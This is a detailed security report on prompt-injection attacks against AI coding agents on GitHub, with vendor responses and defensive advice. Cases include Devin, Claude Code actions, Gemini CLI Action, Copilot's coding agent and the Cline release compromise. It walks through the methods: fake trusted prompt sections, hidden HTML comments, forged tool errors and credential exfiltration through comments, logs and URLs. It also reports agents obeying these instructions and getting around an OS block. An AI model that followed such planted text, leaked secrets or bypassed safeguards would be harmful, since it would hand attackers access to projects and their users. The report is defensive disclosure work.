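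A script in a page can see only what the page holds and what the model types into it, not the model's prompt. The program serving the page is a bigger risk, because if the reviewer starts the stranger's version of the app, the stranger's code runs on the runner and can read any file that program is allowed to read. The firewall should stop the program from sending those files out directly, but the program could still pass them to its own page in the browser. Only the localhost limit would then keep the files from reaching the stranger. The attack would need no prompt injection beyond getting the reviewer to open the page.

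Playwright's *Networking and Security*, an older page of the documentation, tells users never to browse untrusted web content with the connector, because a page can escape the browser and run code on the machine. A page from a stranger's fork is untrusted content. GitHub's runners are temporary, which limits the damage, but a company's own machines may hold more sensitive data and stay in use longer.

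### How one request carries a token

Suppose Tidebook now adds its own browser connector without the localhost limit, so that Copilot can check the company's test website. Copilot can also read the issue tracker, where a colleague once pasted a 40-character access token into a ticket. A stranger opens a pull request with text telling Copilot to look up that ticket and open a page on the stranger's site with the token in the address.

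If the model complies, the browser sends the address to the stranger's server, which records it in its log, as web servers normally do. That completes the theft, even if the page is blank or missing. The reviewer doesn't need to click anything or submit a form, and the connector handles the request as an ordinary page read.

A cap on the length of addresses would slow this down but not prevent it. An ordinary address has room for the whole token, and if a filter let through only one character per request, the attacker would need 40 requests. A random token of 40 letters and digits contains about 238 bits (40 × log₂ 62), so even requests that each revealed a single yes or no could deliver it in about 238 visits. Limiting where requests can go is far more effective than limiting what they contain. If GitHub's default limit works as described, the first request would fail and the attacker would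 have to fall back on the review comment, which colleagues can see.

Tidebook could let the reviewer's browser open only its test website. That works if the company controls the entire domain. But many teams publish a preview of each pull request on a shared hosting service where anyone can open an account, and a rule that allows every address on that service also allows an attacker's pages.

### When the browser is logged in

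After a person signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, which the browser attaches to later requests. The site then treats each click as that person's, even when a model chose it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, the developer Willison quotes a warning from the security team at Brave, a browser company, that if a user is signed in to a bank, merely asking an AI browser to summarise a Reddit post could let an attacker take money or private data. Brave is developing a competing assistant, but its reasoning doesn't depend on its motives. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib had already reported an indirect prompt injection flaw in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.

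A code reviewer on a fresh runner has no logins unless a team saves a signed-in session so that Copilot can check pages behind a login. With that session, an injected instruction could make the reviewer read customer records on those pages, and change them if the click tool is available. The same risk exists when a developer has connected an app on localhost to the real database. A test account with invented data would give the reviewer nearly everything it needs.

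Playwright also preserves cookies and login state between sessions by default. On a self-hosted runner that keeps its disk between jobs, a login from one job might still be there when the next review starts. The server has an option to keep the browser profile in memory instead. Another option hides listed passwords from the model, but the maintainers describe this, too, as a convenience, not a security boundary.

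In the code editor VS Code, by contrast, a developer is present, and GitHub's (2026) browser tools need the user's approval for sensitive permissions on each site. The agent can't grant itself these permissions, and administrators can list the sites that agents may reach. An automatic review has nobody to approve anything, so its protection has to come mostly from the list of sites.

### What researchers have got browser agents to do

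The best-documented attacks on an agent's browser tools involve Devin, a coding agent from Cognition that works on its own machine with a command line and a browser. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, tested Devin in April 2025 and published the results between 6 and 8 August, according to Willison's *The Summer of Johann*. In these tests, Devin was writing and debugging code, not reviewing pull requests.

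Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes a test in which Rehberger asked Devin to investigate a GitHub issue that mentioned a support tool. Devin's browser followed the link to a website Rehberger controlled and downloaded a program. The operating system refused to run it, so Devin changed the file's permissions and tried again, which gave Rehberger remote control of the machine. Devin also followed complex instructions placed in the issue itself, but Rehberger found the attack much more reliable once the browser had left GitHub for his page. A working localhost limit would block the browser from reaching that page.

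His second post, *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* (Embrace The Red), covers theft. Devin collected the secrets stored on its machine and opened a web address with the data attached, much as in the Tidebook example. In another run, it pasted access tokens for Jira and Slack into an outside website. Devin had unrestricted internet access by default, so no network restriction blocked the transfers.

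The third attack made a private localhost address public. Devin had a tool that gives a program on its machine a public web address, so that users can try out an app. In Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, Devin refused Rehberger's first attempt to exploit this tool, but complied when he split the request between two planted pages. The first page had Devin start a web server that shared its machine's files, and the second had it publish that server and leak the new address. Rehberger could then browse the files. Anyone relying on a localhost limit should check whether the agent has another tool that can make local servers public.

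Cognition acknowledged the reports within days, but over the next 120 days it didn't answer his questions about fixes, and his posts don't mention any. He found that one route was already closed because Slack did not automatically fetch links that Devin posted, which he attributed to an earlier decision by Cognition. His main advice was to block outgoing connections by default and to ask a person to approve sensitive actions outside the chat. Copilot's localhost limit follows the first recommendation.

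Later work has concentrated on browsers for the general public. The security company LayerX built a web page puzzle whose last step sent the agent to a GitHub repository to copy login details. All six products it tried passed the details to the attacker, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, according to TweakTown's *Security researchers trick AI browsers into revealing passwords using BioShock-inspired prompt injection*. LayerX notified the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. It says only OpenAI produced a working fix, though Anthropic attempted a patch. The test used a planted file, so it measured whether the agents would obey, not what real users had lost. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes such results partly to design, since each of a browser agent's tools moves data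 between a trusted and an untrusted area, often without adequate controls.

The Playwright connector itself has also had a security flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) rates 7.2 out of 10 for severity. Before Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 0.0.40, the connector didn't check which website a request came from. A malicious page open in a person's browser could therefore pose as a local address and call the connector's tools, without the attacker having to deceive a model. The flaw matters for connectors that listen for network requests, a setup more typical of a developer's computer than of a review runner.

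In version 0.0.55, Microsoft also stopped the browser from opening files on the machine it runs on by default and restricted uploads to the project's folder, according to NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.55*. Before that, blocking outside websites did not by itself keep the browser away from the machine's files. Teams that run their own copy of the connector and pin its version to guard against a hijacked package need to move to a newer version when Microsoft makes fixes like these.

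## Comment and Control: three vendors' agents that leaked credentials

Johann Rehberger collected Devin's secrets on a website he controlled. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published three attacks in which the stolen credentials appeared on GitHub itself, so the attacker did not need a separate website. Guan found the first attack alone, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the same idea on other vendors' agents.

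Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) describes attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot's coding agent. Only Anthropic's tool is strictly a code reviewer. Google's agent works on issues (bug reports and requests filed on a repository), and Copilot's agent writes code. But like many AI reviewers, all three run on a GitHub runner with credentials, a shell and text from strangers in the prompt.

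### Why the attacker needed no server, and usually no click

The name plays on "command and control", the security term for the system through which an attacker sends orders to hijacked computers and collects what they steal. In Guan's attacks, GitHub serves as that system. The attacker posts the orders in a title, an issue or a comment. The agent reads them as part of its work and returns the stolen data in a comment, a log entry or a commit. A company that watches its network for connections to unfamiliar addresses would see nothing odd, since an agent on GitHub routinely exchanges data with GitHub. The attacker also has no server that anyone could trace or shut down.

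Guan contrasts these attacks with the more familiar prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page and waits for someone to ask an assistant about it. On GitHub, opening a pull request or filing an issue can itself start a workflow, so the attacker decides when the agent runs. The Copilot attack is a partial exception, because a person has to assign the issue to the agent.

Who can carry out such an attack depends on what triggers the workflow. As Guan acknowledges, GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, so a stranger can steal credentials from a pull request review agent only if the project has chosen a riskier trigger or loosened that default. Workflows triggered by an issue or a comment have no such protection unless the project adds a check, so the Gemini attack, which targeted an agent that isn't a reviewer, was probably the one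 of the three open to the most people.

### Claude Code Security Review: a pull request title

Claude Code Security Review is a GitHub Action, a packaged component that projects add to their workflows. It uses Anthropic's model, Claude, to check pull requests for security holes. According to Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, Guan looked at it first because he was curious about how outside text reaches such an agent and affects what it does.

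The action copied the pull request's title into Claude's prompt without cleaning it. It didn't limit Claude's tools, so Claude could run shell commands on the runner. It also passed Claude all of its own environment variables, which workflows commonly use to deliver secrets. While handling a title written by a stranger, Claude could therefore read the key to the project's Anthropic account and the workflow's GITHUB_TOKEN, and nobody was there to approve its commands.

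The start of Guan's pull request title made it look as if the pull request's details had ended, so the rest of the title looked like instructions from the action. Claude ran the commands in the title and listed their output as a security finding. The action posted it as a comment on the pull request, as it would any other finding.

Guan's first report to Anthropic, in October 2025, showed only that Claude would run a harmless command and publish the output. Lyons writes that Anthropic asked whether the method could reach anything more sensitive, such as a GitHub token or an Anthropic key. Guan showed that it could reach both.

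The Anthropic key would be more useful to an attacker than GITHUB_TOKEN. The token expires when the job ends, leaving little or no time to use it after it appears in a comment, while the key works until somebody revokes it. Guan warns that the method also exposes any other secret in the runner's environment. That could include server passwords if a project deploys from the same workflow.

The stolen values also appeared in the workflow's log. Guan considers the log stealthier, because few people open it and an attacker can collect the credentials there without leaving a trace in the conversation. Lyons adds that the attacker could then hide the attack by changing the title to something like "fix typo", closing the pull request and deleting the bot's comment. Deleting the comment would take more than an ordinary account, since GitHub doesn't let outsiders delete other people's comments.

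### Gemini CLI Action: an issue and its comments

Google's action connects its Gemini model to a project's issues. The prompt includes the issue's title, body and comments, so an outsider whose injection attempt in the title fails can keep adding to what the agent reads by posting comments.

Guan and his colleagues opened an issue with an instruction in the title, then posted comments that pushed further each time. One piece of planted text imitated the prompt's layout. It came after the section where the action places outside material and was written to look like a new section of trusted content that permitted the agent to share credentials with the user. Gemini then posted the project's Gemini API key as a comment on the issue, where anyone could read it.

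An attacker can type headings just as Google does, and can study the prompt's layout beforehand because Google publishes the action's code.

Guan's evidence shows that this attack and the one on Claude both worked, but he doesn't give a success rate or count the attempts. A success rate matters less here than in a test of a model's general reliability, because an attacker with a free account can post unlimited comments. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites a review of 78 studies that found every coding agent tested to be vulnerable, with success rates above 85% for attackers who adapted their wording to the target.

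### Copilot's coding agent: an issue that a colleague assigns

The attack on Copilot took more preparation. GitHub had given the coding agent three protections against credential theft, on top of the model's own training and instructions, but they did not stop the attack. Environment filtering strips sensitive variables from what the agent's shell receives. Secret scanning checks the agent's changes for text that looks like a credential before they go to GitHub. The third is a network firewall.

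The attacker files an issue with an ordinary request for debugging help and hides instructions in an HTML comment, which doesn't appear on the page. A maintainer sees only the request and assigns the issue to Copilot. In Guan's demonstration, Copilot followed the hidden instructions, saved the data in a file and opened a pull request with that file. If the repository is public, the attacker only has to download the file.

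Guan recovered four credentials from it: GITHUB_TOKEN, a token for the Copilot service, a one-time code for the job and a GitHub personal access token. All four came from the agent's MCP server. Keeping credentials in the connector instead of giving them to the model offers less protection when the connector runs on the same machine as the agent's shell. Losing the personal access token could do the most damage. If an administrator had stored it to let Copilot read the organisation's other private repositories, the thief could read them too for as long as the token remained valid.

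GitHub requires a person to review the agent's pull requests before merging them. That rule keeps bad code out of the project, but it gave no protection here because the file was readable as soon as Copilot pushed it.

GitHub's limits on who can start the agent and whose comments it reads didn't prevent the attack either. The maintainer who assigned the issue had write access, and the hidden instructions were in the issue itself, which the agent has to read to learn its task. Assigning a stranger's issue in effect lets the stranger direct the agent, and here the maintainer hadn't seen most of the instructions.

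Some projects may remove even this step. GitHub offers automations, which run the coding agent on a schedule or in response to repository events, without a person starting each task. According to GitHub, automations ignore events from people without write access by default, but a project can choose to accept them. Whoever creates the automation also chooses which tools it can use. If strangers can trigger the automation, that choice matters more for safety than any wording in the prompt.

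### How hidden text got past a filter for hidden text

Guan's attack worked only because text in an HTML comment reached the agent. Yet GitHub documents a filter for the coding agent that removes HTML comments from users' input, which seems to rule out such an attack.

Timing may explain this. GitHub settled Guan's report in March 2026, he published in April, and the sentence about HTML comments was in GitHub's documentation by early June. The documentation gives no start date for the filter, so GitHub could have added or fixed it because of his report.

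The filter may also have been running but missed Guan's instructions. GitHub describes filtering an HTML comment "in an issue or pull request comment", which could mean issues and pull request comments, or only the comments on either one. He hid them in the body of the issue, which the narrower reading excludes. The filter could also have missed them because of a bug.

GitHub's replies to Guan don't help to choose between these, because they discuss the exposed credentials and never mention the hidden comment. A maintainer can still test how the filter behaves now by creating an issue with a harmless hidden request, such as a particular title for the pull request, assigning it to Copilot and checking whether the title appears. A second test should put the request in a comment below the issue, since the filter may treat the two places differently.

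If the filter now works everywhere, attackers have lost a good way to hide instructions, but they can still use visible text. They could put an instruction near the end of a long error log, where a busy maintainer probably wouldn't read it. The filter also doesn't move the credentials out of the agent's reach.

### What the vendors paid and what they changed

All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid Guan and his colleagues, though the amounts had little to do with how much harm an attacker could cause with the leaked credentials.

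| Agent | Reported | Reward | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | October 2025 | $100, in November 2025 | 9.4 out of 10 |
| Gemini CLI Action | No date given | $1,337 | None given |
| Copilot's coding agent | No date given | $500, in March 2026 | None given |

The score is on CVSS, the industry's standard scale, where 9 or higher is critical. Anthropic first set it at 9.3, then raised it to 9.4.

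Anthropic replied that it had not designed the action to withstand prompt injection. Its documentation now says so, and advises projects to use the action only on pull requests they trust. Lyons reports that the documentation also recommends the GitHub setting that holds workflow runs for all outside contributors until a maintainer approves them. This advice is sensible, but it keeps the tool from reviewing strangers' pull requests, which are the most likely to hide a deliberate flaw. A maintainer who approves runs by habit would also let a malicious title through. GitHub has historically exempted `pull_request_target` from this approval setting, so projects that use that trigger should check whether the setting affects their reviewer.

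Anthropic also changed the action's code to block the command Guan had used to list the programs on the runner. Guan objects that another command gives the same result, and that the action should permit only the tools a reviewer needs. In an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he said a reworded attack would still work in principle. He based this on the tools Claude still had, and hadn't tried to fully bypass the fix.

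Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added guardrail prompts to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives first, and had left Gemini's tools unchanged. The new prompts may block the wording that Guan's team used, but they rely on the model to distinguish Google's text from an outsider's. The fake trusted section worked because Gemini failed to do that.

A project could limit Gemini's tools itself, but until this year the limit may not have worked. Elad Meged of Novee Security, which sells automated penetration testing, attacked Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, the program behind the action. He used the security settings that Google recommends for workflows that read untrusted text. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Gemini CLI did not enforce one of the restrictions the operator had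 configured. This flaw is different from Guan's, but it means that a project that followed Guan's advice and restricted the agent's tools could have been less safe than its settings suggested.

GitHub at first closed Guan's report without action. It called the finding a known issue with no significant security risk, but also said it couldn't reproduce the problem. Guan then reverse-engineered the agent's published program and showed GitHub the filter the company had written to keep these credentials away from the agent's shell. GitHub reopened the report and paid him. In its final reply, GitHub still called the issue a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict the exposure further.

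That description is fair but incomplete. The problem does come from running the agent's commands on the same machine as the credentials. But engineers don't write filters for exposures that pose no real risk, and Guan's evidence seems to have changed GitHub's mind for that reason.

In its June account of the coding agent's protections, GitHub doesn't mention any change to how the runner holds credentials. Its March roadmap for GitHub Actions includes narrower access to secrets and an outbound firewall, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. Narrower access would leave an attacker less to steal, but a firewall would not have stopped these three attacks unless it also cut the agent off from GitHub.

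Guan recommends treating an agent like a new employee and giving it only the tools, secrets and network access its job requires. He compares prompt injection to phishing. Employees have to open messages from outside the company and some will be fooled, so a careful company limits what each one can reach. An agent that summarises issues, for example, doesn't need a token that can change the repository. But Guan concedes that an agent's need for secrets conflicts directly with its need to read strangers' text. His advice can limit what a successful attacker gets, but it can't guarantee that an agent won't be fooled.

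### Whether the vendors should have warned their users

When Guan published, none of the three vendors had assigned the flaws a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws) or issued an advisory (a notice telling users what is wrong and what to do about it). Lyons asked all three for comment, and none responded.

Guan told Lyons that he knows some users have pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version. Pinning protects against hijacked updates, but it also blocks fixes. If Tidebook had pinned Anthropic's reviewer in September 2025, it would still be running the release that was vulnerable to Guan's original title. Its maintainers would learn of the danger only if they happened to reread the documentation. Their security scanner wouldn't warn them, because scanners don't flag a flaw that has no CVE, as The Next Web points out.

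The vendors haven't publicly argued against issuing advisories, but their replies to Guan suggest what the argument would be. An advisory normally names the affected versions and a version that fixes the problem. If the cause is that language models sometimes follow planted text, no version fixes it, and a vendor that announced a fixed version would encourage users to trust an agent that is still vulnerable. On this view, the warning belongs in the documentation as a condition of using the product, which is where Anthropic put it. The Next Web adds that the industry has no established framework for disclosing such flaws and that the known remedies are partial at best.

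I find this argument persuasive for prompt injection in general, but much less so for Guan's cases. Anthropic judged the flaw critical and then changed its code, so users had a worse version and a better one. Leaving the action's shell unrestricted and the title unsanitized were ordinary software choices, and Anthropic could have described them without claiming to have solved prompt injection. An advisory can also recommend different settings when no fix exists.

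Google has since published such a notice for the Gemini CLI flaw that Meged reported. The advisory gives the flaw a score of 10.0, the maximum, and its title describes an update to the trust model. Meged told Help Net Security that planted text was only the means of delivery in his attacks, and that the faults lay in how the software around the model decided what to trust. His case was easier for Google to classify than Guan's because Gemini CLI had ignored a restriction set by an operator, which is clearly a bug. GitHub's failed filter looks like a similar bug, whereas Anthropic never promised the protection that its action lacked.

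Meged, who earned several bug bounties for flaws in Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code action, also told Help Net Security that paying for each bypass separately can make a problem look closed when the underlying exposure remains. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of bad faith, but a private payment of $100 followed by one blocked command fits his description fairly well. A public notice would at least have let outsiders judge whether the fix was enough.

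The urgency of the warnings depends partly on whether anyone has used these attacks. The Next Web writes that attackers already exploit vulnerabilities of this kind, but it names no theft through any of the three agents. Guan reports only his team's demonstrations. An attacker who took credentials from a log and left the conversation untouched might well have gone unnoticed, so the lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none.

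GitHub runs Copilot's coding agent itself, so customers have no old version to replace, but a warning could still have prompted them to check their old issues. Guan advises projects to check whether issues they previously assigned to Copilot contain hidden HTML comments. A project that finds one with instructions in it should replace any credentials the agent held at the time. Few maintainers will think to do this unless GitHub tells them to.

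## Claude Code's GitHub Action: two reported flaws and two attacks on live projects

Claude Code Security Review, the first agent that Guan attacked, only does security reviews. Anthropic's general-purpose action, claude-code-action, runs the coding agent Claude Code for whatever task a project's workflow sets, from reviewing pull requests to sorting new issues. More than 10,000 public workflows use it, according to Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper in *When an AI agent came knocking*, the monitoring company Datadog's account of an attack on its own projects. In the first half of 2026, researchers reported several ways to steal credentials through the action, and attackers used planted text against projects that ran it. One project ended up with a tampered release, and in two others Claude refused to follow the planted text.

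### What the action may do, and for whom

The action runs in one of two modes. In interactive mode, Claude responds when somebody mentions it in an issue, comment or review, changing code and pushing commits if the request requires it. In automation mode, Claude runs a prompt from the workflow file whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the opening of a pull request.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, a project must supply two kinds of access. One is a stored secret, either an API key or a token tied to someone's Claude subscription, which is used to run the model and bill for it. The other comes from the Claude GitHub App, an identity under which Anthropic's software acts on repositories whose owners have installed it. The action needs read and write access to files, issues and pull requests. But the same app serves Anthropic's other GitHub features,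 and GitHub doesn't let an owner accept only some of an app's permissions, so the owner also grants write access to workflow files, among other things. A project that wants to grant only the three permissions the action needs can register its own app.

Each run gets the app's token from Anthropic's server instead of reading one stored in the repository. To prove where it is running, it uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a system in which GitHub signs a statement naming the workflow and the repository. GitHub puts the web address and temporary credential needed to request this statement in the run's environment variables. Anyone who copies those two values while they still work can get the app's token too.

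Before Claude starts, the action checks the account that triggered the run. The account must always belong to a human, and on issues and pull requests it must also have write access to the repository. A project can allow particular bots, and it can waive the write-access requirement for particular users or for everyone.

These rules shut out nearly all outsiders. Anthropic's sample review workflow does too, because runs from forks don't get the model key under its `pull_request` trigger. A maintainer who wants Claude to review outsiders' changes or sort their bug reports has to loosen at least one of these restrictions.

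### A check that trusted every bot

RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that in January 2026 the action's write-access check let any GitHub App through without looking at its permissions. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that although administrators normally choose which apps to install, any app can open an issue on any public repository, even one where it isn't installed. An attacker could register an app, install it on their own repository, and use it to file an issue with the target. Interactive mode blocked this because it also checked for a human, but automation mode did not yet have that check.

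The attacker still had to get Claude to follow malicious instructions. RyotaK's example was the workflow Anthropic used to sort issues in Claude Code's own repository. It let Claude read and edit issues and list labels, but gave it no general permission to run commands. He wrote an issue description that looked like an error message from the tool that fetches issues, followed by a suggested fix. Claude took it for a failed read and tried the fix. Claude Code doesn't need approval to run a few commands that only display files, and Claude used one of them to read the system file that lists a process's environment variables. It then copied the contents into the issue with the editing tool it had for sorting.

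The variables included the two values for requesting an OIDC statement. An attacker could use them to repeat the exchange with Anthropic's server and collect the app's token, which can write to the repository's code and workflows.

Anthropic ran a similar automation in the repository that holds the action's own source code, so the flaw also threatened other projects that used the action. A project's workflow file only names the action, and GitHub downloads the code from Anthropic's repository for each run. Anthropic's examples use "v1", a label that covers a long series of releases. An attacker with write access to the repository could point that label to their own code. Every project that used the label would then execute that code on its next run, with the project's model key and often a token for its repository. The attacker wouldn't have to deceive Claude again, and a project's own rules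 about who may start the agent wouldn't prevent this.

A project that had pinned the action to an exact commit would have been safe until it next updated, so RyotaK slightly overstates the risk when he writes that every repository using the action would have been compromised. He presents the takeover of the action as a scenario, and his evidence is a demonstration of the leak and a test commit he made through the flaw. Anthropic fixed the bypass on 16 January, four days after his report, by adding the check for a human to automation mode.

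### The example that let everyone in

The next day RyotaK reported a problem that needed no bypass. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues turned off the write-access check for everyone, because such a workflow is meant to handle strangers' reports. The documentation called this setting a significant risk and reserved it for workflows with very limited permissions, such as permission to write to issues. RyotaK objects that write access to issues also lets an attacker edit or delete other people's issues. The model key is a valuable secret whatever the workflow's permissions, and the action published a publicly readable summary of each run.

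He also worked out how an attacker could get from there to the whole repository if the project also used Anthropic's standard interactive workflow. The attacker has the sorting agent leak its token in the public summary. When a maintainer opens an issue that mentions Claude, the attacker uses the token to edit the issue before Claude fetches it. Claude then reads the attacker's text in an issue that a trusted person opened, during a run that can request the app's token. This route is probably much harder than the bot one, because the attacker has to make the edit before the stolen token expires with its job.

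Anthropic addressed these reports in several rounds between February and April, and RyotaK lists the problems as fixed from version 1.0.94. The action no longer publishes the summary by default. It now removes secrets from the environment of programs that Claude starts, and it ignores issues and comments edited after the trigger. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid RyotaK $4,800 in all. He has reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, and he advises against letting everyone use the action, even when its permissions look harmless.

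The rule about edited text later turned out to have a gap. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* reports that version 1.0.185 of the action took the user's permission from one event and the cut-off time for comments from another. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes how a collaborator with GitHub's triage role, who can manage issues but not change code, could wait for a maintainer to start a run, move the cut-off forward and add text that Claude would read. Both writers work for CodeAnt AI, which sells its own code reviewer, but Anthropic's score of 7.5 suggests that it took the report seriously. The attacker needs a role in the project, which an outsider doesn't have.

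### The tool outside the sandbox

Removing secrets from the programs that Claude starts still leaves the model key in Claude Code's own process, which needs it to work. Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool, Read, runs inside that process. Microsoft's threat researchers reported in June 2026 that planted text could make Claude use Read to fetch the key.

They had started their research after seeing people plant instructions for several vendors' AI workflows in public repositories. One person hid them in an HTML comment in an issue. Another filed what looked like a feature request for diagnostic telemetry on a copy of a large documentation project. The request led the agent step by step to find a page, add invisible hostile code and open a pull request with the change. Had a maintainer merged it, the code would have stolen the session tokens that keep the site's visitors logged in. Microsoft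 thinks the attacker was using the copy to test which instructions worked. The attack relied on the agent's permission to propose changes and didn't involve a leaked credential.

The researchers built a test workflow that any user could trigger, because that setting switches on Anthropic's strongest protections. Shell commands then ran in a sandbox, an isolated area with the secrets removed from its environment, but the Read tool ran outside it. The planted text presented the task as a compliance review and asked Claude to write out the key in a slightly altered form. The pretext overcame the model's tendency to withhold credentials, and the alteration kept GitHub's secret scanner from recognising the key. Depending on the workflow, the key could then leak through a comment, a web request or a log. On a public project, anyone can read the workflow file to find out which.

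An hour of automated probing by a frontier AI model didn't find the flaw, and the team succeeded only after giving a model the code and directing its work. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and on 5 May Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.128, in which Read blocks access to some sensitive system files. RyotaK and Microsoft had targeted the same file, RyotaK with a shell command and Microsoft with Read. The key presumably remains in the running process, so its safety depends on every tool there blocking access to it.

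Microsoft's main advice, the "Agents Rule of Two", is to avoid combining the three conditions of Willison's trifecta, with the third broadened to include changing something as well as sending data out. The broader condition also covers the documentation attack. Microsoft also recommends a separate key for each workflow, with alerts when one is used from an unfamiliar address. It treats a stricter system prompt as an extra layer that stops simple attempts.

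An issue-sorting agent has to break this rule to be useful, since it reads strangers' reports, needs a model key and applies labels. The solution is to separate reading from acting, as Hamsen and colleagues do in a sample workflow for labelling pull requests. An ordinary step saves the title to a file. Claude may only read that file and write one category into another. A later step checks that the category is one of three permitted words and applies the label, and the sample passes the workflow's token to that step alone. As long as Claude Code enforces the limits on its tools, a planted instruction can do no more than produce a wrong label. If it doesn't, the instruction could do more harm, because Claude's step holds the model key and the job has permission to request an OIDC statement.

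### Cline: from an issue title to a tampered release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude answered new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and Claude could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

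The security researcher Adnan Khan spotted the danger within days and later described it in *Clinejection*. The workflow copied each issue's title into Claude's prompt. In a copy of the repository, Khan wrote an issue title containing a tool error message and a request to install a helper package. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt. A package can run its own code during installation, so Claude never saw the commands inside it.

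The workflow itself had little worth stealing, just a token that could read the public code and write to issues, and the model key. Khan found a route to more valuable credentials through GitHub's cache, where workflows keep downloaded packages to save time. Workflows on the default branch share one cache, so an attacker could use the triage run to force out the genuine entries and leave tampered ones. Cline's nightly release workflow would later load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials. The credentials for the nightly version could also publish the main one, because the marketplaces tie credentials to a publisher and npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, ties them to a package.

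Khan reported this privately on 1 January and tried three more times to reach the company. He got no reply beyond a ticket number and published on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and started replacing credentials. The next day, somebody wrote to Khan claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked. He passed this on, and Cline answered that it had revoked everything, but it had deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page it checked showed no active tokens.

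On 17 February, at 3:26 in the morning Pacific time, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It differed from version 2.2.3 only in its version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, about eight hours later. The Hacker News (2026) reported that StepSecurity, a company that protects automated workflows, counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. Automated systems download packages too, so fewer people may have been affected. The tampering didn't affect Cline's editor extensions. Rizwan calls the harm to users low because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but the attacker could have used the token to publish malware.

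Nobody has published the issue or log that would prove the thief got in through Claude. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with the triage workflow and what a third party did with the token, but doesn't document the steps between. Khan calls the workflow the most obvious path but says the entry point is unclear. He found strange failures in Cline's nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, with traces that matched a cache-attack tool he had released. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also notes that the method of theft has not been publicly confirmed. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a bug hunter came across Khan's test before Khan published and used the same injection. This account fits the dates and is probably correct.

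Prompt injection was only the first step. Cline had also given the agent a shell, let its release workflow trust a shared cache, left a report unanswered for 39 days and deleted the wrong token. Avoiding almost any one of these mistakes would probably have prevented the release. Cline has since removed its AI triage and stopped using the cache where publishing credentials are present. It now publishes to npm through OIDC, so there is no stored token that could remain valid after a failed clean-up. An attacker inside the publishing run could presumably still use that run's own access, as RyotaK's work suggests. Cline also issued an advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which none of the three vendors in Guan's cases had done when he published.

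### hackerbot-claw: Claude refuses, and ordinary scripts give way

Four days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the workflows of well-known public projects. Its profile claimed it was an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, reconstructed the campaign for StepSecurity from public run logs. Datadog's own report covers the attacks on two of its repositories.

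| Target | What the attacker controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| avelino/awesome-go | A script that the workflow ran from the fork | Theft of a token with write access |
| project-akri/akri | A script that the workflow ran from the fork | Attacker's code ran |
| microsoft/ai-discovery-agent | A branch name that the workflow pasted into a command | Attacker's code probably ran |
| DataDog/datadog-iac-scanner | A file name that the workflow pasted into a command | Harmless commit on a new branch |
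| aquasecurity/trivy | A setup file that the workflow ran from the fork | Theft of a personal access token, then takeover of the repository |
| RustPython/RustPython | A branch name that the workflow pasted into a command | Command started, then failed |
| ambient-code/platform | CLAUDE.md, which Claude read as guidance | Claude refused |
| DataDog/datadog-agent | Issue text, which Claude read | Claude refused |

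The attack on Trivy, a widely used security scanner, did the most damage and involved no language model. The stolen token let the attacker make the repository private, delete years of releases and push a suspicious file to the project's editor extension. Sharma's totals for compromised targets range from four to six out of seven, apparently because some of the attacks only partly worked.

The ambient-code/platform project used claude-code-action to have Claude review pull requests. Its workflow differed from Anthropic's examples in almost every important way. It used `pull_request_target`, fetched the outside contributor's branch, let anyone start the agent and gave the job write access to the code. It also told Claude to begin by reading CLAUDE.md, which came from that branch. Copilot now takes its instruction files from the head branch too.

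In the first pull request, the attacker replaced 109 lines of project guidance with a friendly request to alter the README, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request. The second contained a subtler version that looked like the project's normal review policy. Claude, running on Sonnet 4.6, recognised both as attacks, followed none of the instructions and opened its reviews with a warning to the maintainers. The second review took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents. Sharma could follow Claude's reasoning because it appeared in the run's public summary, a feature that RyotaK had reported as a leak.

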